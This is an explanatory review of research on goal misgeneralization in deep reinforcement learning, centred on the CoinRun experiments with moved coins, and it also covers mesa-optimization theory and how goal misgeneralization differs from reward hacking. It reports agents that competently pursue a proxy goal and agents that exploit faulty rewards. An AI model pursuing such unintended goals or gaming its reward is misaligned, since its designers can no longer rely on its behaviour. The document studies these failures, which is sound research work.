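# How deep reinforcement learning agents fail in unfamiliar situations: breaking down or competently pursuing the wrong goal

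## Two ways a trained agent can fail in a new situation

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network controls an agent, meaning a program that acts in a game, a simulation or a robot, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. These agents can become very good at handling the situations they train in, but they are much less dependable in new ones, where they can fail in two different ways.

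An agent learns to play a platform game, running and jumping from left to right past monsters and crates. In every practice level a coin lies at the far right end, next to a wall, and only the coin earns reward. After enough practice the agent reaches it nearly every time. Then the experimenters move the coin to somewhere in the middle of the level. The agent may break down, walking into a monster or jumping against the same crate until time runs out. Or it may play as skilfully as before, but run past the coin and finish at the wall. It earns nothing in either case. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) built this test from the game CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and found that their agent generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

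An agent that flails has lost its skill, while one that runs past the coin is still skilled but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues think the second failure may be more dangerous, because a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incapable one only causes accidents. This ranking may not hold in every case, since an incapable agent driving a lorry could also cause severe harm.

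### How the agent learns

At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is simply a number. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening part of the AI company's introduction to the field, sets out the standard terms. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one attempt at a level. The return is the total reward in an episode, often with later reward counted for less:

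return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the start, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. In CoinRun the coin is worth 10, and Langosco and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so the agent gets a higher return by reaching the coin sooner. A coin reached after 100 steps adds about 9.05 to the return, and one reached after 500 steps adds about 6.06.

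The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, this rule is a neural network, a long calculation with many adjustable numbers called parameters. In the CoinRun agents, the network takes the colour values of the screen's pixels as input and outputs a probability for each possible move. Nothing in the input marks the coin as the goal. The network can use only patterns in the picture, and any pattern that reliably accompanies reward in training can help it earn that reward.

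Many agents have two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which chooses the actions. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation, and this estimate is used only to train the actor. Training makes an action more likely if it brought more reward than the critic estimated, and less likely if it brought less.

Most of the experiments on this question train both parts with proximal policy optimization, or PPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, which alternates between having the agent play with its current policy and adjusting the network several times using the record of that play. PPO compares the probability of each action under the new policy with its probability under the old one, and does not reward moving the ratio beyond a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. If the old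 policy jumped with probability 0.30 and the jump turned out well, raising that probability above 0.36 brings no further gain. PPO limits the change because, according to OpenAI's guide *Proximal Policy Optimization*, each step should be as large as possible without causing performance to collapse.

Reward therefore shapes the policy only through the agent's play during training. The network's response to an image unlike any from training is a by-product of how it learned to handle the training images.

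### What training leaves open

Levels for these experiments usually come from a generator, a program that builds a different level from each starting number. In the usual test on Procgen, the suite of games that includes CoinRun, researchers train an agent on 200 levels, then measure its performance on the full range of levels that the generator can produce (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The test levels are new but of the same kind as the training levels. In a distribution shift, by contrast, something about the game itself differs between training and test. The agent is then off-distribution, meaning that it faces situations of a kind that training included very rarely or not at all.

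Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, identify five parts of a task that can shift. The coin game can illustrate them. A shift can change the starting state (the coin lies elsewhere), the observation (the screen has a different contrast), how the policy's choices become actions (a jump command sometimes fails), the dynamics (gravity is weaker), or the reward rule. In their experiments with three training methods in small grid worlds, the ranking of the methods depended on which part changed. They conclude that good performance under one kind of shift does not establish robustness under another.

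A well-trained agent can go wrong partly because training does not settle what it will do in situations unlike those it was trained on. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls the general form of this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on data like the training data. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in the same sense, since 5 and 5 solve it and so do 2 and 8. D'Amour and colleagues studied image recognition, medical prediction and language models, not game agents. They found that models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training could match on ordinary tests and still behave differently on new kinds of tests.

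In the coin game, "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same return on every training level, so the reward does not determine which one a network learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) attributes the outcome to chance, such as the initial values of the parameters, and to inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others. A strong bias can make the outcome quite consistent even though the reward leaves it open. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in agents they trained from several different random starts.

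The reward also does not guarantee that the agent will act sensibly in a new situation. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach a particular object in a maze and then showed them mazes with unfamiliar pairs of objects. They note that the training objective does not constrain behaviour in these new mazes, and that one might naively expect the agents to behave erratically.

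### Intended goals, proxy goals and the levels that separate them

The intended goal is what the designers wanted and rewarded, in this case reaching the coin. A proxy goal is a different goal that earned about the same reward in training, such as reaching the end of the level.

A situation is distinguishing if the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different behaviour. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define the opposite case precisely. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Levels with the coin at the far end are non-distinguishing, because any best route to the end is also a best route to the coin. Moving the coin to a side ledge makes the level distinguishing, but moving it to a narrow corridor on the only way to the end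 does not, because an agent that runs for the end will still pick it up. However many non-distinguishing levels the agent plays, they never give a training signal against pursuing the proxy goal optimally.

In a capability failure, the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal when it is off-distribution. It gets stuck, dies early or moves about aimlessly. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this in their conference slides by changing the contrast of the CoinRun agent's input image. In goal misgeneralization, or proxy pursuit, the agent stays competent off-distribution but pursues a proxy goal.

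The two groups who established the term in 2022 define it slightly differently. Shah and colleagues, unlike Langosco and colleagues, also require that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. Suppose the coin sits on a platform that the agent has never learned to climb, and the agent runs on to the wall. Shah and colleagues would call that a capability failure, even though the agent ran competently. They also use "goal" in a weaker sense than the everyday one. In their definition, an agent has a goal if its behaviour can be viewed as carrying out some task well, whether or not the network represents the goal or the agent desires it.

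### A correct reward can still produce a wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with a better-known problem, a badly written reward that leads to what is usually called specification gaming or reward hacking. If the designers of the coin game had rewarded the agent for every step to the right, thinking that this would speed up learning, an agent that ran past the coin would have been doing what the reward encouraged. In CoinRun, only the coin brought reward, both in training and at test, so the agent's failure was not reward hacking.

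An agent that exploits a faulty reward and an agent with a misgeneralized goal could look identical on video, but they differ in their return under the reward the designers wrote. Langosco and colleagues point out that the first agent scores highly on its faulty reward, whereas the second scores poorly on a reward that was correct. Shah and colleagues attribute misgeneralization to the feedback's limited coverage. The feedback was never incorrect, but several goals were consistent with it. In the AI alignment literature, outer misalignment is a mismatch between what designers want and the reward they write, and inner misalignment is a mismatch between that reward and what the agent pursues.

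The two failures therefore need different remedies. Rewriting the reward would not help the CoinRun agent as long as the coin stayed at the end of each level, because its policy already earned the maximum reward. The agent needed training levels where running to the end did not earn the reward.

The distinction concerns only the reward function, although in ordinary speech designers who never move the coin have specified their task badly. It can still blur in practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels, but concede that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases.

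### Why a score cannot tell the failures apart

Studies of generalization commonly report a success rate or an average return, which can hide how an agent failed. In an invented example, an agent plays 100 episodes in levels where the coin has been moved. It reaches the coin in 40 episodes, ends at the wall without the coin in 45, and ends stuck or dead in 15. The 45 episodes that end at the wall are proxy pursuit, and they make up three quarters of the 60 failures. But the agent's success rate is 40 percent (or its average return is 4 points out of 10, without discounting), and it would be the same if all 60 failures had been deaths.

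The same imaginary agent now plays another 100 episodes, in which the experimenters move the coin and also change the contrast of the screen.

| Invented figures | Reached the coin | Ended at the wall without it | Stuck or dead | Success | Proxy pursuit as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin moved | 40 | 45 | 15 | 40% | 75% |
| Coin moved and contrast changed | 40 | 5 | 55 | 40% | 8% |
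| All 200 episodes | 80 | 50 | 70 | 40% | 42% |

The success rate is the same in every row, but the share in the last column ranges from 8 to 75 percent depending on the shift. An experimenter could get any figure in between by mixing the two shifts in different proportions. A base rate for how often a failing agent is pursuing a proxy instead of breaking down would have to come from this share. If the contrast changed while the coin stayed at the end, the share would be zero whatever the agent had learned, because reaching the end would then count as success. A base rate is therefore of little use unless it is reported with the shifts it covers and the reasons they resemble the ones that matter.

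Researchers can calculate what share of failures are of each kind only if they record how each episode ended. Brown and Young recorded, for every pair of objects, how often the agent reached each one first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck agents on the training levels but proxy pursuit on the shifted levels, so their two figures can't be combined into a share.

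Such counts also have weaknesses. Some successes are luck, because an agent on its way to the wall may bump into the coin. The experimenter has to name the proxy in advance, and may record an agent as stuck when it is competently pursuing a target nobody thought of. And an agent with a fixed habit of pressing "right" will reach the wall in many levels, so an episode that ends there is only weak evidence that the agent is pursuing the wall and would take another route if something blocked its way.

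A low score also doesn't show how much harm a failure did. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that theoretical work often compares an agent with the best possible performance, but an agent can fall short of that without causing harm. They propose comparing the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. By that standard, the agent that runs past a coin has done no harm.

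Shah and colleagues wrote in 2022 that many of their examples were deliberately designed to display goal misgeneralization and so give little evidence of how likely it is. They suggested taking the many features that a training environment holds fixed, such as the coin's position, varying them at test time, and measuring what fraction of them lead to goal misgeneralization. That is a rate per feature, whereas the share in the table is a rate per failed episode, so the two could differ greatly if a few features caused most of the failures.

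## 2017 to 2020: scores collapse in changed games, and a second kind of failure is predicted

Between 2017 and 2020, several research groups showed that agents that had mastered a game could lose most of their score when the game changed slightly. Few of these groups recorded what the failing agents were doing. In the same years, a few AI safety researchers argued, without experiments, that more capable agents might fail differently, by keeping their skills and using them to pursue the wrong goal.

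### Changing a game the agent has mastered

In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained agents on the standard game using A3C, which trains an actor and a critic on many copies of a game at once. They then tested the agents on altered versions without further training. The agents that saw only the screen averaged 0.6 points per episode when the paddle sat a few pixels higher than usual, and 9.6 when there was a barrier in the middle of the screen. The researchers' own method, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects and plans with them, scored 41.4 and 35.2 in the same versions.

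It is unclear how far the A3C agents' scores fell, because the comparison has no A3C score for the standard game. The agents also trained on only 200,000 frames of play, while agents in a study the next year trained on 50 million.

Kansky and colleagues did look at behaviour in one test, where hitting bricks of six colours earned a point and hitting bricks of two other colours lost a point. Training mixed the colours at random, and the test put all the good bricks on one side of the screen and all the bad ones on the other. The A3C agents showed no preference for the good side and scored close to zero. The reported averages fit two explanations. The agents may have had little control over the ball, which would be a capability failure. Or they may have been competent at hitting bricks but indifferent to colour, which would be closer to proxy pursuit, since only about a third of the bricks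 in training were bad and hitting any brick gained points on average.

Atari games offer less contrived changes, because many include alternative modes that their designers added to entertain players. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used 13 versions of four games in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*. Their agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which have no separate actor. The network estimates the return that would follow from each possible action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The agents trained on a game's default version, then played the other versions without further learning. The researchers compared them with agents trained on those versions from the start.

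In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road and scores a point each time it reaches the far side. The agents scored 31.4 on the default version, but only 15.8 on a version in which some cars speed up and slow down. Agents trained on that version scored 29.9, so it was not much harder to learn. In another version, with buses and with more and faster traffic, the score fell to 0.2, but agents trained on this version scored only 4.8, so the low score is weaker evidence of poor transfer. The comparison is clearer in Space Invaders, where the transferred agents scored 259 on a version in which the player's shields moved from side to side, while agents trained on that version scored 754.

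Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agents regularly during training. As training on the default version continued, scores in the versions with heavier traffic rose and then fell. The agents were overfitting, which means they were becoming more specialized to the exact game they trained on. The researchers inferred that the agents had not learned the general rule of going up while avoiding cars. In Hero, a game about rescuing a trapped miner from a series of mazes, they suspected that the agent was memorizing routes. These are reasonable guesses about behaviour, but the study measured only scores.

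Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) give the clearest description of a failing agent from this period in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They built their own copy of Amidar, an Atari game in which the player walks along the lines of a grid, avoids five enemies and earns reward for each stretch of line it covers for the first time. This let them change one thing at a time before play began, such as removing or shifting an enemy, adding a line, marking some lines as already covered, or starting the player somewhere else.

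In one example, Witty and colleagues marked a single line as covered, and the DQN agent's reward fell by a factor of about ten, even though the change had left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. The worst results came from marking one to four lines as covered and from moving the starting point. After these two changes, the researchers saw the agents mostly stand still and often end the episode without covering a single line.

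This was a capability failure, because an agent that stands still isn't competently pursuing any plausible proxy for covering lines. The altered games were still playable, since agents trained with some lines already covered earned 77 percent of the original agent's normal reward, and those trained with varied starting points earned 90 percent.

Witty and colleagues compared activity in the network's last layer during the altered games with its activity during training, and found the largest differences where the agent did worst. The network also overestimated how much reward was coming in the altered games, although its estimates in the normal game were about right. Agents that had started each training episode with 50 random moves, and so had seen more varied situations, earned almost twice as much reward in all the altered games.

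### New levels of the same game

Other experiments kept a game's rules the same and changed only its levels. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained A3C agents in small mazes that contained good objects to collect and bad ones to avoid. The best possible reward in every maze was 2.1. All the agents reached this maximum in their training mazes, so their training scores did not show how well they would do in new ones. The average reward in new mazes was −0.1 for agents trained on 10 mazes, 1.2 for those trained on 100, 2.0 for 1,000 and 2.1 for 10,000.

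The researchers then made some training mazes in which they decided at random whether each object was good or bad, so that nothing learned in one maze would help in another. Agents trained on 100 such mazes still earned the maximum score in training, which they could do only by memorizing the mazes. Random disturbances did not reveal the memorization either. Agents that had memorized their mazes still scored well in them when the game sometimes repeated an agent's previous move instead of carrying out its new one.

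Zhang and colleagues examined some individual paths to understand this resistance to disturbances, but they reported the failures in new mazes mainly as scores. An agent that scored −0.1 may have wandered until time ran out, when the game deducted a point, or it may have gone purposefully to the wrong objects.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI designed CoinRun, the game from the opening example, to measure how many levels an agent must train on before it can play new ones (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). They trained agents with PPO on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, then ran each for 10,000 episodes on levels it had never seen. The scores below are apparently percentages of levels solved, averaged over five training runs.

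| Training levels | Three-layer network: training levels | Three-layer network: new levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on few levels, both networks did far worse on new levels than on familiar ones, but with thousands of training levels the deeper network did almost equally well on both. Cobbe and colleagues reported only scores, but CoinRun scores are better evidence of capability than scores usually are, because an agent that solves 98 percent of unfamiliar levels can clearly run, jump and dodge in them.

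The scores don't show whether the agent was going to the coin. The coin lay at the far right of every new level, just as it had in training, so none of the test levels could distinguish going to the coin from going right. The researchers also made a variant, CoinRun-Platforms, with several coins scattered around each level, but they scattered the coins in training as well.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games meant as a standard test of generalization. CoinRun was the first of them. All 16 games show the agent a small colour image and offer the same 15 actions, so researchers can use one training program for the whole suite. A generator varies the layout, graphics and object placement. The OpenAI team trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. In almost every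 game, the agents overfitted to small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores.

In another experiment, agents trained on levels that always came in the same order, as they do in many older video games. The agents got steadily further through the sequence and seemed to be learning to play. When the levels came in random order instead, the agents scored so badly that the researchers concluded, again from the scores alone, that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

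To set the bottom of each game's scoring scale, the Procgen team also trained a policy with the screen blanked out. In CoinRun, this blind policy earned about 5 points out of 10. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward, so the agent must have reached it in about half of the levels. It could not have been looking for the coin or the wall. Running and jumping to the right would often be enough to reach the coin, and training would have rewarded that habit.

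### Why skills might carry over when goals do not

These results gave little reason to expect that an agent in an unfamiliar situation would act sensibly, let alone pursue a wrong goal competently. People thinking about future systems argued that it might. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguished benign failures, in which a system in a new situation merely performs badly, from malign ones, in which it works competently towards something its designers did not want.

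Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, explained how training could produce the second kind of failure. They started from the idea that a trained network might itself be an optimizer, meaning a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in very well, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues called a network that learns to search this way a mesa-optimizer, and called its objective the mesa-objective.

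Training might favour such networks because prepared reactions become expensive when situations vary a great deal. Hubinger and colleagues expressed this in a simple model. Suppose that there are N kinds of situation and each needs a completely different policy. Training can do a total amount P of optimization, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still in the running. It can spend all of P on preparing reactions, or spend part of it, f(x), on building a network that does x bits of searching for itself whenever it acts. The optimization that benefits each situation is then

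(P − f(x))/N + x

Preparation is divided among all the situations, but the network can use its whole search in whichever one it meets. In an invented example, the total preparation P is 1,000 bits, and building a 5-bit search uses 100 of them. With 10 kinds of situation, preparation alone gives 100 bits for each, and adding search gives 90 + 5 = 95, so search isn't worth building. With 100 kinds, preparation alone gives 10 bits for each, and adding search gives 9 + 5 = 14. Training therefore favours search more as it becomes more varied.

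Search would also help explain why skills carry over to unfamiliar situations. A reaction prepared in training may be useless there, but an agent that searches can work out a new plan. That plan will serve the agent's own objective, though, which has been tested only in the training situations.

Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, but it would have earned the same reward by aiming for anything red. They asked what it would do in mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. It might go to the blue doors, or navigate just as reliably to the red objects. In the second case, they wrote, "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". They added in a footnote that it might also fail to generalize at all, as agents had in most of the experiments up to then.

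Their other illustration was evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Yet people use their intelligence to pursue their own aims, and some choose not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offered this as an evocative analogy and did not expect it to withstand close scrutiny.

Most of the argument was untested, as its authors acknowledged. They described the conditions that lead to mesa-optimizers as very poorly understood. They thought that many networks of the time were collections of well-tuned rules of thumb, and that mesa-optimization would appear mainly in more advanced systems. They also assumed that a network that searched would have a coherent objective, while noting that a network might search without having one, or have one without searching. Researchers would also have struggled to identify a network that did search, because they could see little of what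 happened inside networks and had no precise definition of an optimizer.

The prediction about behaviour can be right even if this account of its cause is wrong. An agent with a fixed habit of running right, and no internal search or objective, will also run past a coin that has been moved. So showing that agents pursue proxies would not prove that they are mesa-optimizers.

The prediction can be reconciled with the collapsing scores because the agents trained differently. Those in the Breakout, Freeway and Amidar experiments had trained on a single version of their game, where the features their skills depended on stayed the same, so a small change could disable them. The best CoinRun agents had trained on thousands of different levels, which forced them to learn skills that worked on new levels, but the coin was always at the end. If varied training makes skills carry over, proxy pursuit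 should be most likely where training varies nearly everything except the feature that separates the intended goal from the proxy. This inference comes from comparing different games and training methods, and none of these studies tested it directly.

### Tests proposed but not yet run

Later in 2019 Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors, suggested treating robustness as two separate dimensions: whether an agent stays capable when its situation changes, and whether it keeps aiming at the intended objective. An agent that stands still in Amidar has failed on the first, and its behaviour then gives almost no evidence about the second.

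Two proposals from the same year described how to test the second dimension in simple games. Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI safety, imagined a maze with keys and chests, where an agent is rewarded only for opening chests and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes would have many chests and few keys, so an agent that gathered every key would do very well. The test mazes would have many keys and few chests, and an agent that had learned to value keys for themselves would keep collecting them long after it had enough.

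Hubinger proposed a maze in which different descriptions of the target, such as its appearance and its location, fit equally well throughout training. Testing the agent in mazes where the descriptions no longer matched the same target would show which one it had learned to follow. In both designs the reward is correct throughout and the agent needs only skills it has already practised, so a capability failure is less likely and a wrong goal is easier to recognize. Other researchers built versions of both tests in 2021 and 2022.

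By the end of 2020, researchers had documented degraded performance in Breakout, several Atari games, mazes and across the Procgen suite. Nobody had yet designed an experiment that showed an agent competently pursuing a proxy goal despite being trained with a correct reward. Such an experiment was already possible, because CoinRun's code had been public since 2018 and the test required little more than moving the coin.

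## 2021 and 2022: moving the coin in CoinRun

Five researchers who had met through AI Safety Camp, a research programme, ran the missing experiment and published it in June 2021. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) called the result an objective robustness failure. Jack Koch, under the username jbkjr, and Langosco announced the work in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss ideas. In their 2022 conference paper, Langosco and colleagues switched to the term goal misgeneralization, which Rohin Shah of DeepMind had proposed, and added several tests of what the agent had learned.

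### Training with a fixed coin and testing with a moved one

Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun so that the agent starts at the far left and dies if it touches a monster or another obstacle. An episode ends when the agent dies, collects the coin or reaches 1,000 steps. In training, the coin was worth 10 points and was always at the far right. In the test levels, it was in a random place that the agent could reach.

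They trained their agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, several times as many as a deep network had needed to master the original game. The agents therefore had ample chance to learn to run, jump and dodge in unfamiliar levels. Their network had no memory and received one frame at a time, so once a missed coin had left the screen, nothing in the agent's input showed that it existed.

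With the coin moved, the agents still got past monsters and obstacles. Sometimes they ran into the coin by accident, but often they missed it and carried on to the wall, and they did this consistently across ten random starts. Collecting the coin ends an episode, but reaching the wall does not. This made no difference in training, because the coin was at the wall. In the test levels, an agent that missed the coin could spend the rest of its 1,000 steps at the wall.

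Langosco and colleagues counted a run as a capability failure if the agent reached neither the coin nor the end of the level, and as goal misgeneralization if it reached the end without the coin. The 2021 version of their paper reported both as results from levels with randomly placed coins, but according to the 2022 paper, the capability failures came from the training levels, where the coin was usually at the end.

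The capability figure therefore measures how skilled the agents were in familiar kinds of level, not how often moving the coin disrupted them. Neither figure counts agents that died on the way to the wall in a shifted level. Moving the coin changes only a few pixels, so there is little reason to expect many extra deaths, but the published figures can't rule them out.

### A few moved coins in training made a large difference

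To see how stable the failure was, the researchers trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. The share of such levels was 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent in the 2021 version, and the graph in the 2022 paper goes up to 20 percent. The researchers then tested every agent on levels where the coin was always placed randomly.

Goal misgeneralization fell sharply when the coin was placed randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, and fell further as that percentage rose. Adam Shimi, commenting on jbkjr and Langosco's post, read the first version of the graph as showing that 2 percent was enough to cut the failure to about a third of its original frequency.

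Two percent of 100,000 levels is about 2,000, and many of those would not have corrected an agent that only ran right, because the coin would have been in its path. In a later repeat of the experiment, an agent trained only with coins at the end still picked up randomly placed coins in 59 percent of levels. If the same held here, running right would have failed to earn the reward in roughly 800 of the 2,000 levels, less than 1 percent of all training levels. Those levels probably had a disproportionate effect on training, because an agent that misses the coin may stay in a level until time runs out and so gather many more steps of experience there than in a level it finishes quickly. Researchers later looked for similar thresholds in other games.

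Shimi also noticed that capability failures became more frequent as the share of random coins rose. He guessed that a small share of random coins might teach an agent that it must do something more complicated than go right, without giving it enough practice to do that well. If so, some training mixtures would reduce one kind of failure but increase the other. Shimi did not know how to test this idea, and the increase in capability failures could have had other causes. For example, an agent that goes after coins may take more dangerous routes.

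DeepMind repeated the experiment, as Shah and colleagues describe in an appendix, but varied how far from the end of the level the coin could be instead of how often it moved. The team used a different training method, V-MPO, and a network with memory. They had almost 100 million levels available for training and kept later ones for testing. For each range of coin positions, they trained the agent ten times, tested the best version from each run on 1,000 episodes, and averaged the results.

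Agents that had only seen coins at the end of the level again ran past coins in the middle. But agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level went to coins placed anywhere, including in the first 80 percent, where they had never seen one. These agents had apparently learned to respond to the coin itself, since an agent that had only learned to search the area near the wall would not have succeeded in the earlier part of the level.

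In this training condition, the coins moved only a short way, but they moved often. The DeepMind team chose positions in steps of 10 percent of the level's length, so the coins apparently lay at 80, 90 or 100 percent, each about equally often. About two thirds of them would then have lain short of the wall. In the earlier experiment, 98 percent of the coins could stay at the end if the rest were scattered across the whole level. Neither study tested coins that moved both rarely and only a short way, which would have been a harder test of how little correction is enough.

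### Does the agent ignore the coin completely?

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would fail if it couldn't see the coin. Agents trained only with coins at the end of the level had a lower rate of goal misgeneralization than this baseline, which suggests that they didn't ignore the coin entirely.

The simplest reading is that the coin had some influence on these agents. A nearby coin might, for example, have drawn a few jumps towards it without changing the agent's general course. The researchers wrote that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely". On this reading, "generally" is right, because the agents did not seek out the coin as one might expect from their training reward, but "completely" is too strong.

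The gap could also come from how the researchers counted failures. They counted a run as goal misgeneralization only if the agent reached the end of the level, so runs in which it died first were excluded. If the baseline treated every uncollected coin as a failure, including those the agent missed because it died, it would be higher than the measured rate even for an agent that ignored coins altogether.

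Shah and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing the same agent with the coin visible and invisible. Their agent, trained with coins only at the end of the level, earned almost the same reward either way. They concluded that it collected coins by running into them by chance as it moved to the end. This supports the claim that their agent ignored the coin. But unlike the original agents, it had a memory and was trained with a different method, so the result can't show that the original agents ignored the coin to the same degree.

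Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* with a setup closer to the original, using 100,000 levels and 200 million steps. In tests on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, the agent collected the coin 59.13 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that it was pursuing coins, because a policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected the coin in 55.50 percent of levels.

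The researchers thought the remaining 3.63 percentage points could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, because an agent that survives longer will run into more coins. When they watched it play, they saw it continue to the right past coins. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible on the screen behind it, so its lack of memory can't explain that case. However, the random policy is a weaker comparison than an invisible coin, because it differs from the trained agent in skill as well as in any tendency to seek coins. Armstrong and colleagues noted that their score was quite different from the one in the original graph, and that one of the original authors had confirmed using a different baseline.

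They mainly wanted to test a remedy, a proprietary algorithm called ACE. ACE collected images from 50 of the shifted levels, without receiving any reward there, and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person chose the second, and the agent trained on this estimated reward for another 100,000 steps. It then collected the coin in 71.70 percent of the test levels, and went back for it in the level where the standard agent had stayed at the wall.

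Even this agent missed more than a quarter of the coins, so a missed coin in these levels isn't always a sign of a proxy goal. The effect of a proxy goal can also be mistaken for a capability failure. In one level, the standard agent stayed on the left, apparently blocked by monsters, while the ACE agent jumped straight to a coin near them. Armstrong and colleagues attributed the difference to the agents' goals, since only the standard agent needed to get past the monsters. The usual criteria would count its getting stuck as a capability failure.

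In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) took an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level and let it hand over control whenever it was uncertain which action to take. An expert agent, trained with randomly placed coins, would then take over. The researchers expected a coin in an unfamiliar place to make the first agent uncertain, but it rarely handed over control when it met the coin, and did so most often at the far right wall.

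One of their interpretations is that the agent registers the absence of the expected coin. But any time spent at the wall may be unfamiliar, because in training the episode had always ended there. The uncertainty at the wall therefore doesn't show that the agent was looking for a coin.

Trinh and colleagues next used the shifted levels to train a separate policy to decide when the expert should take over. When this policy received the screen image, it called the expert 11.4 percent of the time with the coin present and never with it absent. When it received only the activity of the first agent's second-to-last layer, it called the expert less often with the coin present (6.1 percent of the time) than with it absent (13.4 percent). It tended to call the expert near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

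The researchers suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Their evidence is indirect, because a policy trained by trial and error may fail to use information available to it. Earlier layers might also detect the coin even if later layers discard that information. Still, together with DeepMind's invisible-coin test, the result makes it unlikely that agents trained this way have a strong but hidden attraction to the coin.

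### First attempts to find out what the critic had learned

Only the actor chooses the moves, so an agent could run past the coin even if its critic still gave the coin a high value. jbkjr and Langosco wanted to know whether the critic had learned the same error as the actor. They used tools from *Understanding RL Vision*, Jacob Hilton and colleagues' study of a CoinRun agent, to highlight the parts of the screen that raised the critic's value estimate. The coin appeared to raise the estimate in an ordinary level but generally did not in the shifted levels.

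They also looked at features, which are patterns of activity in the network that respond to particular things on the screen. Hilton's team had found one that seemed to detect coins in ordinary levels. In the shifted levels, jbkjr and Langosco found several features associated with coins, some of them mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and called the results somewhat inconclusive. The critic's estimates during one episode were clearer. They may have risen slightly in response to the coin, but rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall.

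The researchers also ran the published model from Hilton's study in their modified game, to check that it had the same problem as their own agent. That model also ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it.

Hilton said the agent was without doubt best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he raised several technical objections to the analysis of its network. The published model had trained on the original CoinRun, while the levels with the moved coin came from the Procgen version, which lacks some grey squares in the top left of the screen. The images therefore differed from the training images in more than the coin's position, and either difference could have changed the network's response.

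Hilton also objected to how the researchers chose features. They had used the shifted levels both to select the most important features and to measure how those features affected the critic. If the coin feature still affected the critic, but more weakly, it might not have been selected and so seemed to vanish. Hilton suggested selecting features in the ordinary levels and then measuring them in the shifted ones. If the effect had weakened, a further check could show whether the network detected the coin less strongly or whether the detection had less influence on the critic's estimate.

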